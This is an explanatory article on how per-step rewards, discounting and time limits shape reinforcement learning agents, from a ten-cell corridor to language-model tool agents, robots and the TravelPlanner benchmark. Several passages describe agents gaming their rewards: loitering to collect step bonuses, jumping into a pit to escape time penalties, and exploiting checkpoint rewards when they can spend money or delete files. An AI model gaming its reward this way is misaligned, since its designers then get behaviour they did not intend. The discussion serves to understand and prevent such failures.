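# How per-step rewards shape the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents on long tasks

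## What an agent trained on rewards maximises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games, simulated robots that walk and, more recently, language models that write code and operate software tools.

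The designer of a task states its purpose through rewards, and the algorithm has no other information about what the designer wanted. The field's working assumption is that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the reward hypothesis, its usual name, and adds that whether it is true depends on what one means by a goal. Whether or not it is true, training pushes the agent to increase a sum of rewards, and the details of that sum affect much of the agent's behaviour.

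### A corridor of ten cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, with a goal in cell 10. It starts in cell 1 and moves one cell left or right at a time. A move left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the agent there. Entering cell 10 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move gives 0.

The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the cell number. An action is one of the available choices, here left or right. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. The rule may involve chance, so "toss a coin in every cell" is a policy, as is "always go right". An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A per-step reward is a number the agent receives after a single action, while an outcome reward is given once, at the end of the episode, for the final result. The corridor as described has only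 an outcome reward. Subtracting 0.1 for every move would add per-step rewards.

Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The direct walk takes nine moves, so its one reward arrives as R₉ and carries the weight γ⁸. With γ = 1 the return is 1. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.99⁸, or about 0.923. (Some authors, Murphy among them, count one more factor of γ for the same walk. That scales every return alike and changes no ranking.)

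Discounting with γ = 0.99 lowers the direct walker's return only slightly, from 1 to 0.923, but it lowers a worse policy's return much more. An agent that tosses a coin in every cell needs 90 moves on average to reach the goal. With γ = 1 and no time limit, its return is still exactly 1, the same as the direct walker's, because it eventually gets there and the sum doesn't depend on when. With γ = 0.99, its return averages about 0.49. Murphy works through a smaller grid of the same kind, where every action looks equally good at γ = 1, only the move next to the goal has any value at γ = 0, and the best policy at γ = 0.9 is the shortest path.

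### How far ahead a discount reaches

A discount that encourages an agent to hurry along a path of ten cells can make the reward for reaching the goal negligible on a path of a thousand. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, so a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 20,000 a thousand steps later.

Practitioners often summarise a discount factor γ by its rough horizon, 1/(1−γ), the number of steps over which actions and their consequences still count. The formula is the return from an endless stream of rewards of 1, which is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 100, the same as the undiscounted sum of 100 such rewards. The weights decline gradually, though, and a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of about 0.37. Murphy offers another reading, in which the interaction has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, so the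 agent can expect to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. If a step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then corresponds to 20 steps, or two seconds.

| γ | Rough horizon, in steps | Return of the direct walk | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.430 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.923 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.37 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

### Value and advantage

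The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, and it depends on the policy as well as the state. With γ = 0.99, cell 5 has a value of 0.961 for the direct walker, which has five moves to go, and 0.595 for the coin-tosser.

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. It is defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a there and following the policy from then on. Suppose the coin-tosser in cell 5 moves once and then returns to tossing coins. Its expected return is 0.642 if it goes right and 0.548 if it goes left. The average is 0.595, so the advantages are about +0.047 for right and −0.047 for left. The advantages in a state always sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

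### From rewards to changed behaviour

Value-based methods learn an estimate of Q for each state and action, and the agent then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The best-known of them, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the new state, r is the reward just received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets the size of the correction. In the corridor, all estimates start at 0 and stay there until the agent first reaches the goal by chance, when the estimate for "right in cell 9" rises. On the next direct walk, the estimate for "right in cell 8" rises too, because that move leads to cell 9, where the highest estimate is now above 0. If η = 1 and every episode is a direct walk, the increase takes nine episodes to reach cell 1. Using one estimate to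 correct another is called bootstrapping.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, usually a neural network with parameters θ, instead of keeping a table of estimates. The agent runs some episodes, and the algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action it took. It then changes the parameters in proportion to A × ∇log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Actions that did better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely, so the coin-tosser in cell 5 would start to choose right more often. The comparison with an average matters because returns are noisy and, in a task like the corridor, never negative, so raw returns would reinforce almost anything the agent did. Many methods, of which Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)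 is the most familiar, train a second network, the critic, to estimate the average. Some newer methods for language models instead use the average over a group of attempts at the same task.

### Finishing the task and running out of time

An episode can stop because the task is over, as when the agent enters cell 10, or because an experimenter with limited computing time cuts it off after, say, five moves and puts the agent back in cell 1. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard open-source library of training environments, calls the first "termination" and the second "truncation". After termination the agent can receive no more reward, so the value of whatever follows is 0. After truncation the agent could have received more, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the last state's value instead of 0.

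Confusing termination with truncation makes the value estimates wrong. A direct walker stopped after five moves stands in cell 6, four moves from the goal, where its value is 0.970. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as a real ending uses 0 instead, so the move from cell 5 to cell 6 looks worthless. The choice also affects how the agent learns to behave. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the best policy may cross the line in a skid that would end in a crash a moment later, whereas under truncation the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

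The right treatment depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that if it is, the remaining time is part of the state and the agent needs it as an input. In one of their examples, an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives −1 on every later step. The best strategy is to jump at the last possible moment, but an agent can't do this without knowing the remaining time. When they gave the remaining time to an agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it learned to throw itself forward and fall just as time ran out, a "photo finish" that gained some distance.

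When a designer wants a robot to keep hopping indefinitely, the time limit serves only to restart the robot often and vary its experience, so the agent should bootstrap from the last state instead of treating it as terminal. With this correction, Pardo and colleagues used episodes of only 200 steps to train a Hopper agent that went on to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements on other simulated bodies from treating time-outs as non-terminal, most of all on tasks where agents often reach the default limit of 1,000 steps. It also says that researchers often don't document this choice.

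### What counts as a step

Every formula above counts steps, and the designer decides what a step is. For a simulated robot, it is one round of motor commands. Hopper's million steps in two hours average about seven milliseconds each. In chess, a step may be one move, and in an arcade game, one choice of buttons.

Papers on language models differ in what they count as a step. The smallest step is one token, which is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the episode as the complete response. Nothing in the environment is random, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token. *Attention as a Compass* (2025), which deals with written reasoning, treats a whole sentence or paragraph as one action.

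Tools complicate the choice of step, because a language-model agent writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output joins the text that the model reads next. The state therefore grows one token at a time while the model writes, then by a whole block when the output arrives. *Turn-PPO* (2025) attributes extra noise in the critic's training to this unevenness. *CAPO* (2026) notes that the environment changes only when it receives a complete action, however many tokens the action contains. Several papers therefore count a full turn as the step, including *Agent-R1* (2025). *SeeUPO* (2026) compares the token and turn versions and considers turns the more natural unit for long interactions. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software-engineering agents, a step is one tool call, and the agent can call "finish" before it reaches the maximum number of steps. *Multiscale Policy Optimization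 for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) keeps both levels, with turns made of tokens and a single reward on the last token of the last turn.

When rewards are discounted, it matters whether a step is a turn or a token. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls of 150 tokens each and receives one reward at the end. If γ = 0.99 applies per turn, the final reward has a weight of 0.68 at the first turn. If it applies per token, the weight at the first token is below 10⁻²⁶. A discount factor or per-step penalty is therefore almost meaningless for these systems unless its unit is stated.

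### Learning from rewards and learning from demonstrations

An agent can also learn by copying a demonstration, which is a recording of an expert's behaviour. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the usual arrangement. A person performs the task, by remote control or with their own body, while the agent records which action the person took in each state and derives a policy from these pairs.

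In the corridor, a demonstration would be a list of nine entries that pair each cell from 1 to 9 with "right". A learner can fit that list without any reward or notion of a goal. When the expert walks straight, copying the list and training on the return produce the same nine moves, so an observer who sees only the walk cannot tell which method produced it. The results can differ when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert always steps back once on first reaching cell 4. A faithful copy (with enough memory to tell first visits from later ones) includes the detour. An agent trained on the return with γ = 0.99 tends to drop it, because the two extra moves lower the return from 0.923 to 0.904.

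A demonstration needs someone who can do the task. Knox and Stone note that most people can't control a robot with too many moving parts for a simple controller, or pilot a helicopter in simulation. Judging the result is often easier than producing it. Apprenticeship learning combines demonstration with reward. An algorithm infers a reward function from a period of human control, then trains an agent on that function.

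### Where "shaping" comes from

When an outcome reward is too rare for an agent to learn from, designers often add rewards along the way. This practice is called reward shaping, a name that comes from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding it by hand. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, identifies this as the first time Skinner had shaped behaviour this way, although he had studied the principle for years. The term "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in a *Scientific American* article in which Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high by rewarding it whenever its head rises above a line on the wall, then raising the line.

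*The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) describes how a writer for *LOOK* magazine brought Skinner a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner had apparently never tried shaping on a dog. He put horizontal stripes on the wall, used the photographer's flash to signal that meat was coming, and set it off for higher and higher jumps. The training took 20 minutes. Peterson acknowledges some luck, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers.

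Roboticists took up the word "shaping" in the 1990s. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a chosen behaviour, and *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) modelled Skinner's successive approximations on a mobile robot. By the time Konidaris and Barto published *Autonomous Shaping* (2005), the term had two relevant meanings in machine learning. It could mean starting the agent on an easy version of a task and gradually making it harder, which is close to Skinner's successive approximations, or keeping the task the same and adding intermediate rewards for progress. Knox and Stone note that reinforcement learning researchers now mostly use the term for methods that combine these extra rewards with the environment's own in a single signal.

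The newer meaning omits a safeguard in Skinner's procedure. Skinner stopped rewarding a low jump once Agnes could jump higher. A fixed bonus in a reward function keeps rewarding the early approximation throughout training, and it counts towards the return exactly as the reward for the goal does. Some bonuses provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they have to take a particular mathematical form.

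## Deciding whether a long task needs rewards before the end

The designer first chooses whether to reward only the final result or also progress along the way, such as reaching a checkpoint or finishing a sub-task. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language-model agents and found that a single signal at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers mostly respond by building denser signals for individual steps. These signals take work to build and bring their own risks, so it helps to know when a task can do without them.

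### The odds of succeeding by chance

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end only if it follows the one correct sequence. An agent that guesses succeeds about once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. Until its first success, every episode returns 0 and every advantage is 0, so training doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

If the agent also gets a reward at a checkpoint after every fifth choice, provided it has made no mistakes so far, random guessing reaches the first checkpoint about once in 32 attempts. Once training has made those five choices reliable, finding the next five again takes about 32 attempts. The four searches take about 128 attempts in total, plus the practice needed to make each stretch reliable. A reward after every choice reduces the search to 40 attempts. In general, with N choices and k options for each,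 the search takes about kᴺ attempts without checkpoints and (N/m) × kᵐ with a checkpoint every m choices. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) formally defines this intermediate case as labels at fixed intervals, between the extremes of a label on every step and none before the end.

Most agents start with some skill, which makes them much more likely to complete a task. If an agent gets each choice right 90% of the time and can't repair a mistake, it completes 12% of 20-step episodes, which is plenty to learn from. On a 200-step task, the same agent succeeds less than once in a billion attempts. If it gets each choice right 99% of the time, it completes 13% of the 200-step episodes.

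### Noise that grows with the length of the episode

The algorithm has to find a success and also work out which actions led to it. Suppose the agent now receives one point for each correct choice, but learns only the total, at the end. An agent that guesses will almost always score something, so it doesn't need a long search to find a reward. But the update for each choice depends on the whole total, most of which comes from luck on the other choices.

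We can calculate the size of this effect from the policy-gradient update in the previous section. If a coin-tossing policy has one adjustable parameter (the log-odds) for each choice, and we subtract the average total reward as a baseline, the average update to each parameter is 1/4 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of √(N−1)/4. The noise is therefore √(N−1) times the signal, or about 4.4 times at 20 steps and 32 times at 1,000. Averaging over n episodes divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about 19 episodes in the short task and 999 in the long one. This noise would disappear if each choice had its own reward and the update for that choice used only that reward.

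This problem is much milder than searching for a single right sequence, because the number of episodes grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of doubling with every added choice.

### The case for paying only at the end

An agent can collect an outcome reward only once, and it can reach the outcome by any method. Suppose the 20-choice task also has a 12-choice solution that the designer didn't foresee. With an outcome reward alone, both routes earn the same undiscounted return, and any discounting favours the shorter one. If the designer adds three checkpoints worth 1 each along the longer route, that route earns 4, while the shorter one misses the checkpoints and earns 1.

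*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that step rewards are safe if, in every situation, each action with the highest total of future step rewards also has the best expected outcome. A step reward that looks sensible in isolation can fail this test because the condition applies to the cumulative total. The condition also fails if several actions tie for the highest total and one of them leads to a worse outcome. When a trained model scores the steps, training on those scores alone can also collapse, as *PRPO* (2026) describes.

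Outcome rewards can also teach a model to judge individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct, with a reward only for the prediction. If the prediction depends on which steps are valid, training favours thoughts that accurately reflect which steps are valid. The argument fails if training doesn't make the predictions accurate, or if errors in individual steps have little to do with the final result.

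Rewarding the outcome still requires a good test of it. *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that many reported solutions on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, reflect weak tests or leaked training data instead of genuine fixes.

### What the theory proves

Until recently, the usual view was that learning from outcomes must be far harder than learning from step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the difference is only a polynomial factor in the horizon. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only its total reward. It looks for a per-step reward function whose sums best match those totals, uses that function to fill in the missing rewards, and then runs any standard algorithm for recorded data. With probability at least 1−δ, the error in the estimated return of a policy is at most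 a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the horizon, n is the number of episodes and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data.

C concerns single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose the data for the 20-choice task come from choosing each action by coin toss, and the state is the number of choices made so far. Each correct action appears in half of the episodes, so C is 2 for the correct sequence. The full sequence appears in only about one episode in a million, so a bound based on whole episodes would include a factor of a million.

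Jia and colleagues show that shared states limit how far fitted rewards can be too high early on and too low later while still giving the right totals. If many different beginnings lead to the same state, and many different endings follow it, the errors can't cancel in every combination. But a language model's state is normally all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this token-by-token setting their coverage measure essentially reduces to coverage of whole episodes. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for language models, which prompted much of the debate. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the outcome is a sum of step rewards.

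Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many recorded episodes a learner needs when it sees only each episode's total reward. To get within ε of the best return on a task of H steps, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² with step rewards. The extra factor of H means roughly 20 times as many episodes for a 20-step task. Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, much like the noise example above, so the extra episodes are needed purely because H rewards are combined into one number.

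They also show that the result no longer holds when the outcome is not a sum. If an episode succeeds only when every step does, a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even with C no greater than 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather their own data. They proved that about C′H³/ε² episodes are enough, where C′ describes how varied the reachable situations are. This is within about a factor of H of a comparable result for step rewards. They scale total rewards to between 0 and 1, so their powers of H aren't directly comparable with Ren and Xie's. The proof assumes that the learner's candidate functions include the true rewards and values and can represent every intermediate update. The general algorithm also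 requires a computationally inefficient optimisation. Chen and colleagues found exceptions even among two-step tasks. When rewards depend on d features in a particular non-linear way, outcome-only learning needs a number of episodes exponential in d, while about d²/ε² are enough with step rewards.

These theorems are about how much data an ideal learner needs. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse a setting closer to how laboratories train language models. If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of outcome checks needed grows roughly with 1/α. If the model does no better than guessing, a response of N tokens with k options each can require kᴺ checks. Checking after every token reduces this to about N × k. For 20 binary choices, these formulas give the million and the 40 checks calculated above.

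In the experiments, step rewards raised the average success probability on problems where the starting model had almost no chance of success, while outcome rewards left it at zero. In the analysis, the error bound grows in proportion to N if the learning rate is constant. An adaptive learning rate removes this factor, so some of the apparent difficulty of long tasks comes from the choice of algorithm. However, the analysis favours step rewards because it assumes one correct response per prompt and a step checker that is never wrong.

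### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares reward designs on the TravelPlanner benchmark. In this benchmark, a language-model agent searches a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it satisfies every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every hard constraint, such as the budget.

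They used versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (1.5B, 3B and 7B). The original models almost never succeeded, so Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful episodes from a stronger model, which averaged 9.2 tool calls each. They then applied reinforcement learning with 1,000 new requests, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts, here eight, at the same request. The four rewards were:

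- **Sum:** all the evaluation scores added together, including the share of rules met in each category.
- **Category:** a point for meeting all the commonsense rules, a point for meeting all the hard constraints, and a point for overall success.
- **Success only:** 1 for a successful plan and 0 for any other.
- **Staged:** the sum for the first two passes through the training requests, the category reward for the next two, and success only for the last.

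The first percentage in each cell below is the success rate on 1,000 TravelPlanner test tasks. The second is the average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, where the agent's only tool was a Wikipedia search.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Sum | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Category | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
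| Success only | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

The gaps between rewards are too small for Wu and colleagues' firm conclusions that small models need staged rewards, that the 7B model does better with the sum, and that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because success-only never came first. With 1,000 test tasks, the 95% margin on the difference between two success rates near 60% is about 4 points, if the two sets of results are independent. The sum beat success-only by 1.9 points at 7B, and the staged reward beat the next-best reward by 1.1 points at 1.5B and 1.7 at 3B. The 5.8-point gap between the sum and the staged reward at 7B is larger, but the table gives one figure per combination, with no measure of how much a second training run would differ. Training with any of the four rewards clearly gave much better results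 than fine-tuning alone.

The results on other tasks are also mixed. At 7B, training with the sum reward lowered average accuracy from 41.9% to 36.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the travel task. But the success-only reward also lowered it, to 38.7%, so the detail in the sum reward can't fully explain the drop. The Bamboogle benchmark alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the sum reward's loss. At 1.5B, the sum reward did better than success-only on these benchmarks, and at 3B they tied.

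### Detailed grading is not early payment

The sum, which Wu and colleagues call a "dense" reward, grades the plan in detail, but the agent receives it as a single number after writing the complete plan. It gets no separate reward for a useful search or a good hotel on day two, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token it wrote. All four designs are therefore outcome rewards in this report's terms, so the experiment can't show whether rewards before the end would help. Wu and colleagues list step-level bonuses as something to try.

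Detailed grading helps an agent find its first success. If all eight attempts at a request fail, a success-only reward gives them all 0, and GRPO gets no training signal. A summed score ranks a plan that meets seven commonsense rules above one that meets five, which gives GRPO a signal to train on. But the score doesn't identify the tool call that caused a failure, and it doesn't remove the noise from the rest of the episode.

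Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained Qwen3 models on the same benchmark with very similar rewards, but without first fine-tuning them on successful episodes. Their 8B model started at a 0% success rate. It reached an average of 39.9% over five runs with the detailed reward, but all five runs with the success-only reward collapsed. The 32B model started at 0.6% and passed 42% with every reward. Wu's 1.5B model, which started at 6.9%, also learned from the success-only reward, so the starting success rate looks more important than model size, although the two studies differ in other ways too.

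Zhu and colleagues point out that all their rewards have the same optimal policy, because a perfect plan gets full marks on every criterion. But an agent that can't yet write perfect plans may learn different habits from different rewards. In their detailed reward, a perfect plan scores 5. Suppose the agent can write either a safe plan that meets every commonsense rule and half of the hard constraints, scoring 2.5, or a riskier plan that is perfect 40% of the time and otherwise scores 0. The risky plan averages 2, so the safe plan earns more under the detailed reward, even though it never succeeds.

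### Moving from detailed to sparse rewards

Staged rewards are meant to avoid this problem by giving partial credit early and withdrawing it later, much as Skinner stopped rewarding Agnes for low jumps. The evidence for them is weak so far. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the staged reward gave the 32B model its best average, 47%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Wu and colleagues' study, the staged reward did best at two model sizes, by small margins, and worst at the third.

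Both studies switched rewards on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's progress. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, instead withdrew help as the agent improved. A pretrained model occasionally suggested which way a simulated robot arm should move. The suggestions became rarer as the arm's reward improved, and stopped permanently once the improvement passed a threshold. On several tasks, this cut the amount of practice by more than half. The help was an extra term in the training objective, not a reward, but a designer could use the same trigger to withdraw partial credit.

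### How to choose

The first thing to measure is how often the starting policy succeeds. Wu and colleagues trained their agent with about 155 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 32 requests, or nearly 40,000 attempts in total. A policy that succeeds 6.9% of the time would produce about 18 successes per update. At a success rate of one in 1,000, it would produce about one every four updates, and at one in 40,000, about one in the whole run. The success rate on each request matters too, since the average across requests can be reasonable even if the agent always fails on many of them.

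If the starting policy succeeds at least a few percent of the time, an outcome reward is a sensible default. If it succeeds less often, the designer can fine-tune it on successful episodes, grade the final result in more detail, or add easier tasks, while still giving rewards only at the end. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model only on hard requests, it reached 25.9%, compared with 49.9% when they trained it on a mixture of easier and hard requests. If success is still very rare after these changes, as it may be on a task of hundreds of steps, rewards along the way become hard to avoid.

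Intermediate rewards work best when a program can reliably check the intermediate state and every good solution has to pass through it. "The code compiles" is a better checkpoint than "the plan looks promising". Checking by hand takes more work. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that needs 12 step labels per case instead of one verdict. If the checker is a trained model, the agent learns to maximise a score that includes the checker's mistakes.

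The decision also depends on what happens if the agent exploits the extra rewards. In a simulator, the designer loses some computing time and can fix the reward. If the agent can spend money or delete files, an outcome reward may be better even though training is slower. Designers can limit the risk by giving each checkpoint reward only once per episode and keeping the total small. With a reward of 1 for finishing and four checkpoints worth 0.1 each, an agent that never finishes gets at most 0.4 per episode.

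## Setting a fixed reward or penalty for every step

The simplest reward to add before the end of a task is a fixed number after every action, since it requires no checkpoints and no way to check the agent's work. Designers use a small negative number to encourage an agent to finish quickly, and a small positive one to encourage a simulated robot to stay upright. Either can change which behaviour earns the most reward, because the total depends on how long the episode lasts.

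### What a constant adds to the return

Suppose every step pays a constant c and the episode lasts T steps. The constant then adds this to the return:

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

Subtracting γ times the sum from the sum itself leaves c − γᵀc, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the fraction. When γ = 1, the contribution is cT.

Apart from c and γ, the formula depends only on the episode length T. If every episode has the same length, the constant changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is also true of a task that never ends, where the constant contributes c/(1−γ). More generally, Knox states in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that the best policies stay the same if, from each state, all possible continuations have the same length. Tasks with a goal or a failure state usually break this condition,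 because the agent's actions decide when the episode ends. A positive constant then encourages the agent to prolong the episode (survival bias), and a negative constant encourages the agent to end it (termination bias).

### The pit and the loiterer

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 20 steps for a reward of 1, or fall into a pit after 3 steps, which ends the episode with no reward. With no other rewards and γ = 1, the agent earns 1 for the goal and 0 for the pit. If the designer subtracts 0.1 per step to encourage speed, the agent earns 1 − 2 = −1.0 for the goal and −0.3 for the pit, so the best policy is to enter the pit.

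A 20-step route to a goal worth 1 and a 3-step route that ends without a reward have the same return when 1 − 20p = −3p, where p is the penalty per step. This gives p = 1/17, or about 0.059. In general, the break-even penalty is the goal's reward divided by the number of extra steps needed to reach it, compared with the shorter route.

A penalty below 1/17 is safe for an agent that already knows the direct route, but it may be too high for a beginner. At a penalty of 0.05, the direct route earns 0 and the pit earns −0.15. A beginner that needs 80 steps to find the goal earns −3, much less than it would get from the pit, so training may settle on the pit before the agent has learned to walk straight to the goal. For this beginner, the break-even penalty is only 1/77.

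A bonus causes the opposite problem. Suppose there is no pit, each step gives a reward of 0.1 and the episode stops after 200 steps. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 2 = 3, while loitering next to it until time runs out earns 20. Any bonus above 1/180 makes loitering better. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the difference but doesn't reverse it, since loitering then earns 8.66 and finishing earns 2.65.

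A more capable agent would still make these errors, because they come from the reward, not the learning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any available action that immediately ends its existence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ending its existence is the worst possible outcome. The agent's preference reverses because ending has an implicit reward of 0, which stays fixed when the designer shifts all the other rewards.

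Designers often overlook how rewards add up over many steps. In a user study that Knox describes, 83% of reinforcement learning experts set rewards by ranking states from best to worst. Even if a state deserves a high rank, it can be a mistake to let the agent collect a reward there 200 times.

### Making failure cost more than time

One common precaution is to keep the total penalty from exceeding the reward for success. *Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) uses 1 for arriving, −0.5 for a collision and −0.0001 per step, and requires the penalties on a single path to total no more than the arrival reward. In the pit example with a 200-step limit, the same rule allows a penalty of up to 0.005 per step. Even the slowest arrival then earns at least 0, compared with −0.015 for the pit.

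This rule works for an agent that eventually reaches the goal, but not for one that usually fails. Suppose an agent early in training reaches the goal in 20 steps on 10% of its attempts and otherwise wanders until the step limit, for a total penalty of 1. Its average return is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.81, which is still worse than the −0.015 it gets by falling into the pit. Adding a penalty of 1 for falling in, equal to the penalty for wandering the whole episode, fixes this by lowering the pit's return to −1.015, below that of even an agent that never reaches the goal.

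*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this kind for real robots. The model, from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a pair of robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Each step before the last gives a reward of −1. The last step gives 0 if the attempt succeeded and −C_fail if it failed, where C_fail is a large constant. The method doesn't discount future rewards, so the value of a state on a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

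The arms receive 50 commands a second. If each command counts as a step, the 200-second limit for an espresso is 10,000 steps. With a penalty of 1 per step and no failure penalty, C_fail, a robot that failed after 20 seconds would lose only 1,000, while one that served the coffee after 150 seconds would lose about 7,500. A C_fail of 10,000 or more makes every success better than every failure. C_fail also determines how much extra time is worth spending to make failure less likely. At 10,000, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure lowers the expected return by roughly as much as 100 extra steps, or two seconds.

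The training method is less direct than an ordinary policy gradient. A value network learns to predict the number of steps remaining, and the system uses its predictions to label each recorded action "positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold. The policy then trains on all the recordings with the label as an extra input, and the robot runs with the label set to "positive". On T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased the number of items folded per hour. One would expect this order when the penalty for failure is much larger than the penalty for each step. On espresso and a more varied laundry task, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The practice data, human corrections and labels all contributed to these gains, so the results don't isolate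 the effect of the step penalty.

### Time penalty or discount

Discounting also encourages speed, but it doesn't make the pit attractive. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty, an agent earns 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826, for reaching the goal at step 20 and 0 for entering the pit.

Discounting a goal reward works like a time penalty that continues after the agent fails, whereas an ordinary time penalty stops when the agent falls into the pit. The return of 0.826 for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.174, where 0.174 is the discounted total of a penalty of 0.01 on each of the 19 steps before the last. The return of 0 for falling into the pit is 1 − 1, where the second 1 is the discounted total of the same penalty continuing for ever.

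This advantage depends on failure giving a reward of 0. If falling into the pit gives −1 instead, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted penalty is 0.98 at step 3 but only 0.135 at step 200, so an agent that expects to fail gets a higher return by falling in later.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tasks that pay 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a policy succeeds with probability q and its successes take L steps on average, its discounted return is approximately

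q × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

when γ is close to 1. They prove that for a finite set of policies and a γ close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest success rate and, among those with that rate, the shortest successful episodes. They describe a small per-step penalty as equivalent. A small enough penalty does also put success first, but it charges for the length of every episode, including failures, so between two policies with the same success rate it can favour the one that fails faster.

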